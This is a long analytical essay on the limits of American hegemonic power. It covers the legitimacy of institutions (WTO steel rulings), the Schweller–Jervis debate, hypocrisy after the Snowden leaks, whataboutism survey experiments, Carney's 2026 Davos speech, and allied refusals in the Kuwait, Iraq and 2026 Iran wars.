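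Finnemore's second limit concerns institutions. Dominant states often try to make their power legitimate by putting it into what she calls "rational-legal authorities". The term goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and means bodies that people obey because each was set up under proper rules, whoever is in charge. Governments may accept a decision from such a body even if they would resent it as an order from Washington.

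Other states will accept an international body only if they think it follows its own rules. They would not accept a trade court that always ruled for the United States, for example. A dominant state that founds such a body therefore has to tolerate some independence to get the legitimacy it wants, and officials and judges may use that independence against that state. They have to follow procedures and respect precedents, and over time they may interpret their task in ways the founder never intended.

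The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a good example. Under the old GATT system, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The United States pressed for stronger rules, and from 1995 the loser could no longer block a ruling. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The European Union, Japan and others complained, and in November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States. Bush removed the tariffs the next month, more than a year before they were due to end, and said they had achieved their purpose.

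The WTO cannot force a country to obey its rulings, and the European Union had prepared tariffs on more than $2 billion of American exports in case Bush refused to comply. That threat was probably a large part of why he complied. Still, because of the ruling, the tariffs would have been a lawful penalty, when they might otherwise have looked like the start of a trade war.

A later dispute over steel ended differently. In 2018 President Trump put new tariffs on steel, this time citing national security. The European Union retaliated within months, but Trump kept the tariffs. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in December 2022, and the Biden administration said it would not remove the duties in response. By then the Appellate Body could not hear an appeal, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges until too few remained in December 2019.

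The two cases differ because the United States has long maintained that no outside court can judge its security needs. But other states only threatened retaliation in the first case and carried it out in the second, so fear of retaliation can't by itself explain why Bush gave way and his successors did not. By 2018, Washington seems to have cared less about the court's approval. It could still stop the court from working, although it had lost control of the court's decisions.

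### Schweller's objection

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but did not believe that institutions limit a hegemon's power. As Jervis and colleagues report his reasoning, an institution that depends on its strongest member is that state's instrument and can bind only the others, while an independent institution is too weak to restrain a powerful state that wants to break the rules.

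Schweller therefore needs another explanation for why America's allies did not turn against it after the Soviet collapse. He thinks they trusted the United States because it had little history of conquest and the industrial democracies shared many goals, so they did not need an institution to protect them from American power. In the 2002 exchange he also noted that since the Cold War Washington had enlarged NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and, twice, the Balkans. He doubted that a hegemon bound by institutions would behave this way.

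The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Security Council authorised the use of force in the Gulf, Somalia and Haiti, and Ikenberry's bargain was never meant to stop the leader from acting with other states' approval. A better test is what happens when the leader badly wants something that the institution forbids. The steel tariffs of 2018 are such a case, and they support Schweller's view.

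The dilemma also leaves out cases in between. Bush's retreat in 2003 suggests that an institution may be independent enough to rule against powerful states and still change their behavior, if its ruling makes it easier for other states to punish them and harder for them to justify their actions. This form of binding is limited, because a government willing to accept the consequences can still break the rule.

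Jervis concedes that an institution won't stop a great power at the moment of decision if its leaders think their interests require them to break the rules. But he thinks Schweller looks for the influence of institutions too late. By that moment, years of cooperation may have changed what the government wants, which officials and voters will object, and what tools it has. Jervis doubts that the United States would have guaranteed the security of countries in Eastern and Central Europe if NATO had not already existed. He also argues that lower tariffs under the GATT increased domestic support for more trade, which prepared the way for the WTO. But the economist Douglas Irwin, whom Trachtenberg cites, found that the GATT did not seem to speed up the opening of trade much in its first decade.

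Schweller replies that Jervis's argument is very difficult to disprove. Whenever a state breaks a rule, Jervis can say that it would have broken more rules without the institution. Schweller proposes a test. If Jervis is right, states should break the rules less often over time, even while the hegemon declines. If they break them more often as it declines, the hegemon's power was probably the main reason they had followed the rules.

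Henry Nau, the third contributor, thinks both men underrate how much the kind of state matters. He points out that in Ikenberry's own account, institutions result from the size of the power gap and the number of democracies. Nau argues that states that share standards about when force is legitimate can trust one another despite great differences in strength, but if those standards diverge, "all bets are off".

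### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered it to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN's main climate treaty. These orders did not affect American membership of the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank or NATO.

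Schweller's objection fits this pattern well. The United States could leave institutions it disliked, and it stayed in those that give it a veto, a large share of the votes or command of the forces. Another, more mundane explanation is that some of the 66 institutions it left mattered little to Washington and were easy to leave.

The withdrawals are harder to reconcile with the idea that a leader locks in friendly rules before it declines. Perhaps Trump and his advisers expected American power to last, cared little about what would happen after they left office, or decided that the rules no longer favoured the United States. Marco Rubio, then the nominee for secretary of state, argued this last point at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, saying that other countries were using the old order against America. If he was right, the rules were helping followers that had grown stronger, and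 the leader in the lending example was not getting its influence back.

Ikenberry has become more pessimistic. In a February interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Maben (2026) asked him whether global rules were now more likely to collapse. "A collapse is more likely," he answered, adding that the Trump administration was deliberately trying to dismantle the order.

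He still expects many of the institutions to survive without Washington, though some would be poorer or smaller and China would have more influence over others. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the countries of Western Europe have their own reasons to maintain them. NATO has some legal protection because the United States cannot formally leave without an act of Congress, but a president can still make the alliance ineffective without leaving it.

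The results of Schweller's test are mixed so far. The strongest member has strayed further from the rules, as he would expect of a state that institutions cannot bind. If the other members keep following the rules, habit and self-interest must sustain compliance more than his view allows. The test also requires a hegemon in clear decline, and scholars dispute whether the United States is one. A year or two of evidence is also very little for an argument about slow changes.

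An institution can survive a dominant power's departure but lose its ability to restrain that power. A health organisation that carries on without the United States no longer limits American health policy. Its remaining members can still use it to agree, without American input, on rules that American companies and travellers may have to follow abroad. How much this matters depends on how many states remain and how large their markets are.

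Ikenberry also told Maben that a future president who wanted to return would face considerable distrust, because other governments have now seen Trump win twice. The credibility of a leader's promises is central to his theory. *After Victory* argues that democracy makes those promises easier to believe because its politics are open and its institutions limit what any one person can do. They become harder to believe when alternating governments disagree about them, especially when a president can abandon so much by executive order. Ikenberry wants Congress to take back some of its control over tariffs and security. Without a change of this kind, allies offered a new bargain would have reason to ask for more of its benefits at once, and to give less in return for promises about the years after the next election.

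## How hypocrisy weakens authority, and when it helps

Other governments also judge a leader by how well it follows the principles it preaches. The United States has justified its lead with free trade, democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and each of these has at some point conflicted with another of Washington's aims. Washington could then renounce the principle, give up the other aim, or keep professing the principle while breaking it. Breaking it quietly is often easiest at the time. Finnemore treats the resulting hypocrisy as the third limit on a unipole's power, after its need for recognition and the independence of institutions.

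Hypocrisy, in her sense, combines inconsistency with a claim to moral credit for a principle, which is why people who find out feel deceived. A government that merely misses its own deadline is inconsistent but not hypocritical.

### Judicious and unrestrained hypocrisy

The harder a dominant power tries to look legitimate, the more it is tempted to be hypocritical. A dominant power that had never promoted democracy could back a friendly dictator without contradicting itself, but other countries would have one less reason to see its leadership as legitimate.

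Finnemore compares judicious hypocrisy to good manners and thinks it can help a government reconcile its ideals with its interests, so she doesn't conclude that a unipole should always practise what it preaches. In July 2013, for example, Egypt's army overthrew the country's first freely elected government. American law bars most aid to a government that takes power in a military coup, so the Obama administration avoided the word "coup". This let it keep working with the Egyptian army without renouncing the law or the principle behind it, and critics could still cite both against the administration.

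In her account, unrestrained hypocrisy reduces respect for the unipole and also discredits the values it used to justify its power. The second effect is a problem for the unipole because it will want to appeal to those values again.

Finnemore's distinction is mostly one of degree, and it could easily become circular. If we call hypocrisy unrestrained only after a state has lost authority, we haven't explained the loss. Her later essays with the political scientist Henry Farrell suggest two better tests, which we can apply in advance. The first is whether the state has kept to the principle often enough that people believe it means what it says. The second is whether a particular breach leaves the state's friends room to ignore it.

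### What the leaks changed

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army private, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to the anti-secrecy group WikiLeaks. Three years later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how widely the agency spied on foreign governments and ordinary internet users. Farrell and Finnemore discussed both leaks in "The End of Hypocrisy", a Foreign Affairs essay that Farrell (2013) reprinted in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*.

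They note that few experts were surprised. Most already assumed that the United States bugged European institutions and attacked Chinese computers, and Robert Gates, then defence secretary, had called the effects of Manning's leak "fairly modest". They think the damage came from "documented confirmation" of things other governments had known or guessed.

Allied governments had good reasons to ignore American hypocrisy when they only suspected it. They benefited from the order that the United States maintained, and they worried that public criticism would make Washington more selfish. Washington could also punish critics, for instance by downgrading trade relations. So allies usually complained in private. Rivals such as Russia and China complained publicly, but few people took their lectures on principle seriously.

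Published documents could lead an allied government to object to American spying even though its officials learned nothing new, because the government's political loss depends on what voters believe. Suppose that the government gains 10 from working with American intelligence, and would lose 20 in public support if every voter believed that the Americans were spying on them. If rumours convince 30 percent of voters, the government loses 6 and keeps quiet. If published documents convince 80 percent, it loses 16, which is more than it gains from working with the Americans, and it has to object.

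Farrell and Finnemore think something similar happened in China. American officials had been preparing a campaign to shame Beijing over its hacking. Chinese officials knew that the Americans hacked them too, but avoided a public quarrel. Snowden then confirmed that the United States had broken into the computers of China's armed forces, its mobile phone companies and its most prestigious university. Silence would now have looked weak, and a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson accused Washington of hypocrisy.

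Farrell and Finnemore wrote that the leaks had forced Washington to abandon its campaign. They also expected few people to accept its distinction between stealing trade secrets and spying on armies. Events went against them on both points. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain, and the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the same rule that November. Washington's threats of sanctions may have done more to persuade Xi than any argument, but evidence of American hacking did not stop Washington from getting its rule adopted.

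### How allied governments responded

Brazil reacted most strongly at first. Documents from Snowden indicated that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and on Petrobras, the state oil company. In Farrell (2014), *More on US hypocrisy*, which reprints an exchange with the analyst Michael Cohen, Farrell and Finnemore suggest that Rousseff would have preferred to ignore the spying on Petrobras and keep building economic ties, but couldn't because of public anger. She called off a state visit to Washington and proposed legislation to keep Brazilians' personal data in the country. In December 2013 Brazil bought 36 fighter jets from Sweden's Saab instead of Boeing. Brazilian officials told reporters that the spying had hurt Boeing's chances, though Saab's offer was also cheaper.

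The rupture didn't last. Brazil's congress passed an internet law in 2014 without the data requirement, and Rousseff visited Washington in June 2015.

Germany also protested but largely carried on as before. Angela Merkel complained to Obama after reports that the NSA had monitored her mobile phone. Her government joined Brazil in sponsoring a UN resolution on digital privacy, and in July 2014 it told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave after the discovery of suspected American informants there. But German and American intelligence agencies continued to cooperate, and in 2015 it came out that Germany's own foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on European targets.

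Cohen had expected this. He wrote that Germany might be angry but wouldn't leave NATO over a bugged telephone. He also quoted another 2010 remark by Gates, that some governments deal with the United States because they fear it, some because they respect it, and "most because they need us". These reasons are close to Hurd's fear, legitimacy and self-interest, and Gates put most governments under self-interest.

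Farrell and Finnemore replied that they had never expected allied leaders to be sincerely outraged. Before the leaks, American and allied hypocrisy had supported each other, since both sides pretended not to notice the spying. Afterwards, allied leaders had to act angry, which drew attention to the gap between American words and deeds. In a comment under the 2014 post, Farrell said the theory was about publics. He was betting that voters in some countries would keep politicians from going back to business as usual, even though the politicians surely wanted to.

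Courts mattered more than elections. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The European Union's highest court struck it down in October 2015, largely because of American surveillance, and struck down its replacement in July 2020. European governments clearly wanted the data to keep flowing, and after each ruling the European Commission negotiated a new arrangement with Washington.

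The internet's engineers could respond without any government's permission. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely volunteer body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, declared mass surveillance an attack that designers should work to defeat. As Farrell and Finnemore had predicted, the engineers adopted stronger encryption, which made mass surveillance harder.

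The United States also changed its surveillance practices a little. In January 2014 Obama said it would stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless it had a compelling security reason. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

So exposure hurt the United States mainly where judges, engineers or angry voters could act without waiting for ministers. Cohen was right about the alliances, since no ally closed a base or left NATO because of the leaks.

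### Is hypocrisy worth worrying about?

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks Farrell and Finnemore exaggerated the damage. He argues in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* that American officials can often admit past errors and promise to do better, and that foreigners can see that many Americans disapprove of the errors too. He also argues that there are worse things in world politics than hypocrisy.

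After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Washington's best argument for getting other countries to help was the rule against taking territory by force. Many states in Africa and Asia have borders that fit their populations badly, so this rule protects them. But in 2019 the Trump administration had recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria, and in 2020 it recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. The Biden administration reversed neither decision. Drezner concedes that Russian and Chinese propaganda about American hypocrisy had the advantage of being partly true.

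The political theorist David Polansky doubts that American hypocrisy reduced support for Ukraine. In *Hypocrisy Is Not a Real Problem in World Politics* (2024), he finds little evidence that anger at it decided any country's policy on the war or outweighed its material interests. India, for instance, bought large amounts of discounted Russian oil after the invasion, as a government with no views on the Golan Heights might also have done.

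Polansky objects more generally that Finnemore never traces a material loss back to other states' perception of hypocrisy. He also says that people rarely mention hypocrisy when a policy worked. If he is right, a list of hypocritical policies that went badly proves little, because nobody has compiled the ones that went well.

Polansky's demand for evidence of material losses is fair, and the aftermath of the leaks partly meets it. Companies spent years under legal uncertainty about data transfers, and Boeing probably lost some ground in Brazil. These losses are small for an economy the size of America's. But Polansky asks too much if he expects foreign governments to care about fairness for its own sake. A government that is indifferent to consistency may still refuse to help because its voters care about it.

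He also suspects that critics would be no happier with the same outcome if Washington had been honest about it. A country under American sanctions objects mostly to the sanctions themselves. But people who weren't the target may react differently when Washington admits to acting in its own interest than when it breaks a principle it claims to hold, and there is some experimental evidence on how they react.

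### The whataboutism experiments

Governments often answer criticism by accusing the critic of similar faults, a tactic known as whataboutism. In 2021, for example, Belarus forced a passenger plane to land and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union protested, Russia pointed to a 2013 incident in which the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna during the hunt for Edward Snowden.

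Chow and Levin (2024) surveyed 2,452 adult American citizens online in August and September 2021 to measure the effect of such replies, and reported the results in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*. Each person read two invented scenarios set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreated refugees in detention centres. In the other, it secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. The offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random, and in every version the United States condemned it and promised punishment.

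The researchers then varied the offender's reply. Some participants read that it had no comment or denied everything. Others read that it had accused the United States of a recent and similar act, an older and similar act, or an unrelated one (the torture of terrorism suspects). Participants then rated their approval of the American response and their support for punishing the offender with sanctions. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with "no comment":

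| The offender's reply | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, similar American act | −18 | −10 |
| Older, similar American act | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated American act | −7 | No significant change |

The accuser's identity mattered less than Chow and Levin had expected. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the charge and by 22 when Germany did, though the results for Turkey were less consistent. This counts against the 2013 essay's assumption that accusations from Moscow carry little weight. The accusation may have been more effective because participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed it. In a real dispute people seldom get such clear confirmation, although leaked documents come close.

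In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 Americans, this time including US government replies to the criticism. In the election scenario, none of the replies helped. In the refugee scenario, admitting fault and pointing to reforms recovered 11 points of approval, and citing America's wider record of helping refugees recovered 8. This gives some support to Drezner's claim that the United States can limit the damage by admitting its mistakes, but only on one of the two issues.

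All these participants were Americans judging their own government, so the experiments don't measure whether foreign publics or governments lose respect for the United States, which is what Finnemore's argument is about. They suggest a different problem, which is that a leader's threats are harder to believe when the leader's own voters won't support punishment. Foreign governments may then expect punishment less often (a lower p in the earlier model). How much less is unclear, because participants answered right after reading about an imaginary case, and presidents often impose sanctions without much public interest.

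### Why an accusation can strengthen the rule

As Finnemore points out, it is hard to accuse a state of hypocrisy without affirming the principle it has violated. Someone who calls the United States hypocritical about human rights, for example, is treating them as a standard it ought to meet. This lets weak states and activists use a strong state's words against it, and is one reason she thinks that even principles that are mostly violated can have lasting political effects.

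An accusation of hypocrisy can give a government a motive to move towards its stated principles, as it did with racial segregation in the United States. During the Cold War, Soviet propaganda constantly contrasted American talk of freedom with the treatment of Black Americans. In December 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, in the school segregation cases, that discrimination fed communist propaganda and made even friendly nations doubt America's devotion to democracy. The Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Black Americans had fought segregation for decades, and foreign opinion was at most a supporting reason for the change. The accusation came from a rival superpower that was competing for the same allies, a pressure that a sole superpower wouldn't face.

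Some governments that accuse others of hypocrisy don't want the principle upheld. Belarus, for example, had forced down a passenger plane itself and gained nothing from a rule against doing so. A government that answers criticism by pointing to its critics' own conduct usually hopes the audience will decide everyone is equally guilty and drop the matter.

In the experiments, the accusation of hypocrisy mostly damaged the standing of the government trying to enforce the principle, while the principle itself seems to have survived fairly well. Chow and Levin estimate that nearly a third of the fall in approval came from doubts that the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, and only about 5 percent from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. Several participants wrote that the United States should lead by example, which suggests they still thought the rule was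 good.

### When a leader drops the pretence

A state can avoid charges of hypocrisy by giving up the principles it professes and admitting that it acts in its own interest. Farrell and Finnemore considered this the easiest course for Washington in their 2013 essay. Leaks embarrass a government much less if they only confirm what it has said openly. But they feared that other countries would follow the American example, and that decades of trade and cooperation would then unravel.

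In *Trump's No Hypocrite* (2017), Farrell and Finnemore wrote that hypocrisy requires some awareness of the difference between what one says in public and what one does, and they saw no sign of that awareness in Donald Trump. When a television interviewer called Vladimir Putin a killer, Trump answered that there were many killers and asked whether "our country was so innocent". Farrell and Finnemore allowed that such candour from a president might ordinarily have started a useful debate, but they thought Trump wanted to base American policy on naked self-interest and short-term advantage.

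In 2018 agents of Saudi Arabia, an American partner, killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Farrell and Finnemore's *Hypocrisy is a useful tool in foreign affairs*, published in the Washington Post that November, uses the case to explain that a cruder leader gives up a useful pretence. Earlier presidents could pretend not to know about an ally's crimes, and so keep working with it while still professing American ideals. A state must spend years building a reputation for principle before others will give it the benefit of the doubt. Ronald Reagan contrasted American respect for human rights with Soviet repression, and such appeals helped the United States build coalitions abroad and keep public support at home. Farrell and Finnemore don't want perfect consistency either, because they think that refusing to work with any government that did bad things would be unworkable and probably dangerous.

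Allied leaders also lose a public justification when a dominant power stops pretending to act on principle. A prime minister who wants to send troops to support the United States can tell voters that the troops are defending international law. If Washington says it only wants oil or territory, she has to find her own justification or admit that she is doing a stronger country a favour.

Trump may not have dropped the pretence entirely by 2018. In his statement on Jamal Khashoggi's murder, he declined to acknowledge that the Saudi crown prince had probably ordered it, and Bloomberg Opinion's *Trump's Foreign-Affairs Hypocrisy Is an American Tradition* places the episode in a long history of American hypocrisy. Wisdom of Crowds' *Can Hypocrisy Be Justified* treats his first term as a natural experiment in closing the gap between words and deeds. But he also raised tariffs on allies and questioned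 whether he would defend them, so governments that became less friendly to Washington may have been reacting to those policies rather than to the missing rhetoric.

### Carney at Davos

By January 2026 the United States was making less pretence of respecting international law. Trump told the New York Times that he didn't need it, and he was threatening to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. On 20 January Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Canada had always known the story of the rules-based order was "partially false", because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them and trade rules did not bind everyone equally. He received a standing ovation, according to *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* (Berry and Shelton, 2026).

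Carney borrowed the example of a greengrocer from Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. The greengrocer puts a communist slogan in his shop window to stay out of trouble, whether or not he believes it. Carney said countries like Canada had "placed the sign in the window" and mostly kept quiet about the gap between rhetoric and reality. They did so because American leadership gave them open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security, a bargain that he said "no longer works."

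Leaders rarely admit this, and Carney's admission almost exactly matches the 2013 account of why allies looked away. It fits the rest of that account less well. Canada stayed silent for more than twelve years after Snowden's documents became public, and Carney spoke out after Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of making it the 51st American state. The loss of benefits, and fear of worse, explain the timing better than the exposure of hypocrisy does. Carney also had a political reason to describe Canada's earlier silence as a calculated bargain, since that made ending it look like his own decision.

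Thorsten Benner, who directs a think tank in Berlin, disputes the comparison with Havel in *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026). The United States never forced its allies to profess belief in a rules-based order. It offered them protection and open markets, and they could oppose it on major questions with few consequences. Gerhard Schröder, for example, won the 2002 German election while campaigning against an invasion of Iraq. Benner also thinks removing the sign in 2026 took no courage, because Trump had burned it long before. He thinks critics outside the West may come to miss being able to call American power hypocritical.

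In a reply published by Australia's Lowy Institute, one writer objects for nearly the opposite reason. The writer argues that the greengrocer didn't believe his slogan, but Australians and others did believe in a rules-based order and still do, so the sign should stay up. The writer also worries that Carney's speech will make it harder for Australian ministers to defend the rules without sounding naive.

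Benner's reply implies that before 2025 other states consented to American leadership mainly because they got a good deal. The Australian writer's reply implies that at least some of them also believed in the rules, and might go on keeping them without American leadership. Governments and their voters surely included people with each motive. Critics on the left mostly took Carney's words as an admission. Savage (2026), in *Thinking About the Carney Doctrine*, writes that Carney conceded what they had said for decades, but adds that the old order at least made Western powers appeal to universal principles.

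Carney was not entirely consistent either. Days before the speech, he agreed on a "strategic partnership" with Xi Jinping in Beijing, and at Davos he said very little about Chinese coercion. Benner thinks the "strategic partnership" fits Havel's image of the sign in the shop window far better than the old sign did.

Washington has not given up principle altogether. *What's Driving the Trump Administration's Push to Dismantle the ICC?* (Patrick, 2026) describes the administration's campaign against the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, as an escalation of its war on multilateralism. Yet *America declares international law for thee but not for me* (Lo, 2026) points out that by late July the same administration had signed a statement upholding the 2016 ruling in which another tribunal in The Hague rejected China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea. The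 administration may have signed as little more than a favour to the Philippines, the ally that won the case, but that favour is worth something only if appeals to law still influence other governments.

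## What allies withheld in three wars

A dominant power asks the most of its allies when it goes to war, so wars are good cases for studying what happens when allies refuse. Three American-led wars in the Middle East allow a rough comparison: the war to free Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

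| | Kuwait, 1990–91 | Iraq, 2003 | Iran, to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council mandate | Yes, by 12 votes to 2 | No | No |
| Bases and overflight | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Germany, Spain, Britain and others | Kuwait and others; Turkey refused ground troops | Spain refused; Italy and France refused some flights; Britain refused, then allowed some |
| Foreign troops | Units from 30 countries | Mainly British, with a few Australians and Poles | Israel attacked too; Britain and France helped to defend the Gulf states |
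| Money | Others paid about $54 billion of $61 billion | Washington paid nearly all its own costs | European allies bore higher fuel prices |
| Effect on the campaign | Full use of the region's ports and airfields | No armoured attack from the north | Longer bomber flights; no allied fleet in the Strait of Hormuz |

In 1990 Iraq had just conquered a neighbour, whereas the United States struck first in 2003 and 2026. This explains some of the difference in support, and a mandate alone would not have made the later wars popular.

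### A war that others paid for

On 29 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised states working with the Kuwaiti government to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January. It also asked every other state for appropriate support. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The wait did Washington little harm, because it needed those months to ship its forces to the Gulf.

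Saudi Arabia's consent mattered most. The Pentagon's official history, *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992), admits that at first nobody in Washington could be sure King Fahd would invite American troops, and that the task would have been much harder and more expensive without his invitation. Many cargo flights from the United States stopped at Rhein-Main in Germany or Torrejón in Spain. American aircraft attacked Iraq from NATO bases in Turkey, and B-52 bombers flew from England and from Morón in southern Spain.

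Other governments also paid most of the cost of the Gulf War. According to *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, by April 1992 foreign governments had contributed $53.7 billion of the $53.9 billion they had pledged. About nine-tenths of this was cash. The rest was fuel, water, trucks, chemical detection vehicles and other support, and the Pentagon often had to guess its value. In total, Saudi Arabia gave $16.8 billion, Kuwait $16.1 billion, Japan $10.0 billion, Germany $6.5 billion, the United Arab Emirates $4.1 billion and South Korea about $250 million. Separately, GAO counted about $16.1 billion in economic aid pledged to Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and other countries hurt by the embargo on Iraq.

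The usual figure for the allies' share of the war's cost, about 88 percent, comes from dividing the $53.7 billion by an official estimate of $61.1 billion. The American Legion (2011), a veterans' organisation, uses it. The estimate covers only "incremental" costs, those the United States would not have had without the war, and GAO found that the Pentagon's accounts could not reliably identify them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated only $40 billion. On that estimate, as the Los Angeles Times' *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle* pointed out in 1991, the United States stood to make a profit, and Germany's opposition Social Democrats urged their government not to pay.

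The war cost American taxpayers very little in the end, though official estimates of the amount also differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) puts it at $4.7 billion, while the House Budget Committee Democratic staff (2006) put it at $2.1 billion, after also deducting equipment that the Pentagon lost and chose not to replace.

Legitimacy explains at most part of the refund. The three Gulf monarchies supplied 69 percent of it, and they would probably have paid without a UN vote, because Iraq had overrun one of them and threatened the other two. The UN mandate more likely influenced Japan and Germany. Both read their constitutions as barring them from sending combat troops, so money was the obvious way to help, and the mandate made contributing easier to defend at home. Their $16.5 billion, about 27 percent of the war's official cost, is a more sensible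 ceiling on what the mandate brought in.

Even this is probably too high, because Washington also applied pressure. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly to start withdrawing American troops from Japan unless Japan paid the full cost of keeping them there. Within days, Japan promised more money for the Gulf. The United States also forgave roughly $7 billion in military debt owed by Egypt, which sent about 35,000 soldiers. Some governments in the 1990 coalition believed in the cause, some benefited from joining, and some were afraid to refuse, and it is impossible to separate these groups cleanly.

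Washington accepted limits on its war aims in return. The resolution was about Kuwait, and the coalition stopped fighting once it had driven Iraq out. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have exceeded the mandate and broken up the coalition. They had other good reasons to stop, including the prospect of having to occupy Iraq.

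### Turkey's vote and the northern front

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". The United States considered this enough authority for an invasion. Most of the Council did not, and in February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, largely because Tony Blair, the British prime minister, needed one for political support at home. France said it would veto the draft. The sponsors also failed to win over the undecided members, including Mexico and Chile, and withdrew the draft on 17 March without a vote. The invasion began three days later.

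By then Turkey had refused the most valuable thing Washington asked of any ally in 2003. American planners wanted to attack Iraq from Kuwait in the south and Turkey in the north. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted on a motion to admit up to 62,000 American troops. The motion got 264 votes in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions, but failed because it needed 267, a majority of those present.

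All the usual motives influenced Turkey's decision. Its constitution allows foreign troops into the country only where this is legitimate under international law, and President Ahmet Necdet Sezer said that another UN resolution had to come first. Turks had also lost a great deal of trade with Iraq since 1990, and they feared that a war would produce a Kurdish state on their border. Polls put opposition to the war at around 90 percent, and close to a hundred deputies of the governing party voted against their leaders or abstained. Fear of Washington and the wish for its money gave Turkey reasons to admit American troops. The Bush administration had offered about $6 billion in grants, part of which Turkey could have turned into much larger loans.

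The motion fell only three votes short. A UN mandate could easily have saved it, but so could a better offer or stricter party discipline, which makes the vote weak evidence about how much legality matters in general.

The military consequences are clearer. Dozens of ships waiting off the Turkish coast with the equipment of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division had to go through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and the division entered Iraq only in mid-April, after Baghdad had fallen. In the north, about a thousand American paratroopers dropped onto a Kurdish-held airfield on 26 March and fought beside special forces and Kurdish militias, with far fewer tanks than planned. Turkey did help by opening its airspace on 20 March.

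Accounts differ on whether the lost front mattered after April. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said in 2005 that the insurgency would have been weaker if the division had come in from the north and captured or killed more of Saddam Hussein's loyalists. Tommy Franks, the general who commanded the invasion, claimed that the waiting ships had helped by fooling Iraq into keeping divisions in the north. Both men had reasons to prefer their own version. Rumsfeld's critics blamed the insurgency on American decisions, namely his choice to invade with so few troops and the disbanding of the Iraqi army.

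The United States also paid for this war itself. The Congressional Research Service put military spending on Iraq at $715 billion from 2003 to 2010, against $61 billion for the earlier war. Adjusted for inflation, the figures are $784 billion and $102 billion. The comparison overstates the cost of lacking a mandate, because most of the Iraq money went on an occupation that the earlier war never had, and the Iraq figures use a broader definition of war costs.

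The first year is a fairer comparison. According to the House Budget Committee Democratic staff, the Iraq war cost $51 billion in fiscal year 2003. If Japan and Germany had again covered 27 percent, they would have saved Washington about $14 billion. If the Gulf monarchies had also paid as they did in 1991, the saving would have been around $45 billion, but they had less reason to pay in 2003 because Iraq was not occupying any of them. In October 2003 other governments and lenders pledged about $13 billion, mostly in loans, but this was to rebuild Iraq rather than to cover the Pentagon's costs.

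### Refusals in the first month of the Iran war

Spain was the first ally to refuse in 2026, and it refused the most. In the weeks before the attack, American aircraft had used Rota and Morón, two bases in southern Spain where the United States has had forces since 1953. When the bombing began, Madrid would not let them fly missions from the bases. WYSU's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026) describes what followed. The Americans moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft out of Spain over the first weekend. On 3 March Trump threatened to cut off all trade with the country. The next day his press secretary announced that Spain had agreed to cooperate, and the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, flatly denied it. By 30 March Robles had confirmed that Spain had also closed its airspace to the operation.

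Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said Spain refused because the war was illegal, and that it would not help to break the international law "that protects us all". He also had domestic reasons. His Socialists govern in coalition with smaller parties, and Spaniards remember the slogan "no to the war" from the protests of 2003. The conservative opposition supported the attack on Iran, so another Spanish government might have decided differently. Spain kept refusing despite a threat to its trade, so fear of Washington can't explain its decision, although Sánchez may have doubted that Trump could single out one member of the European Union's common market.

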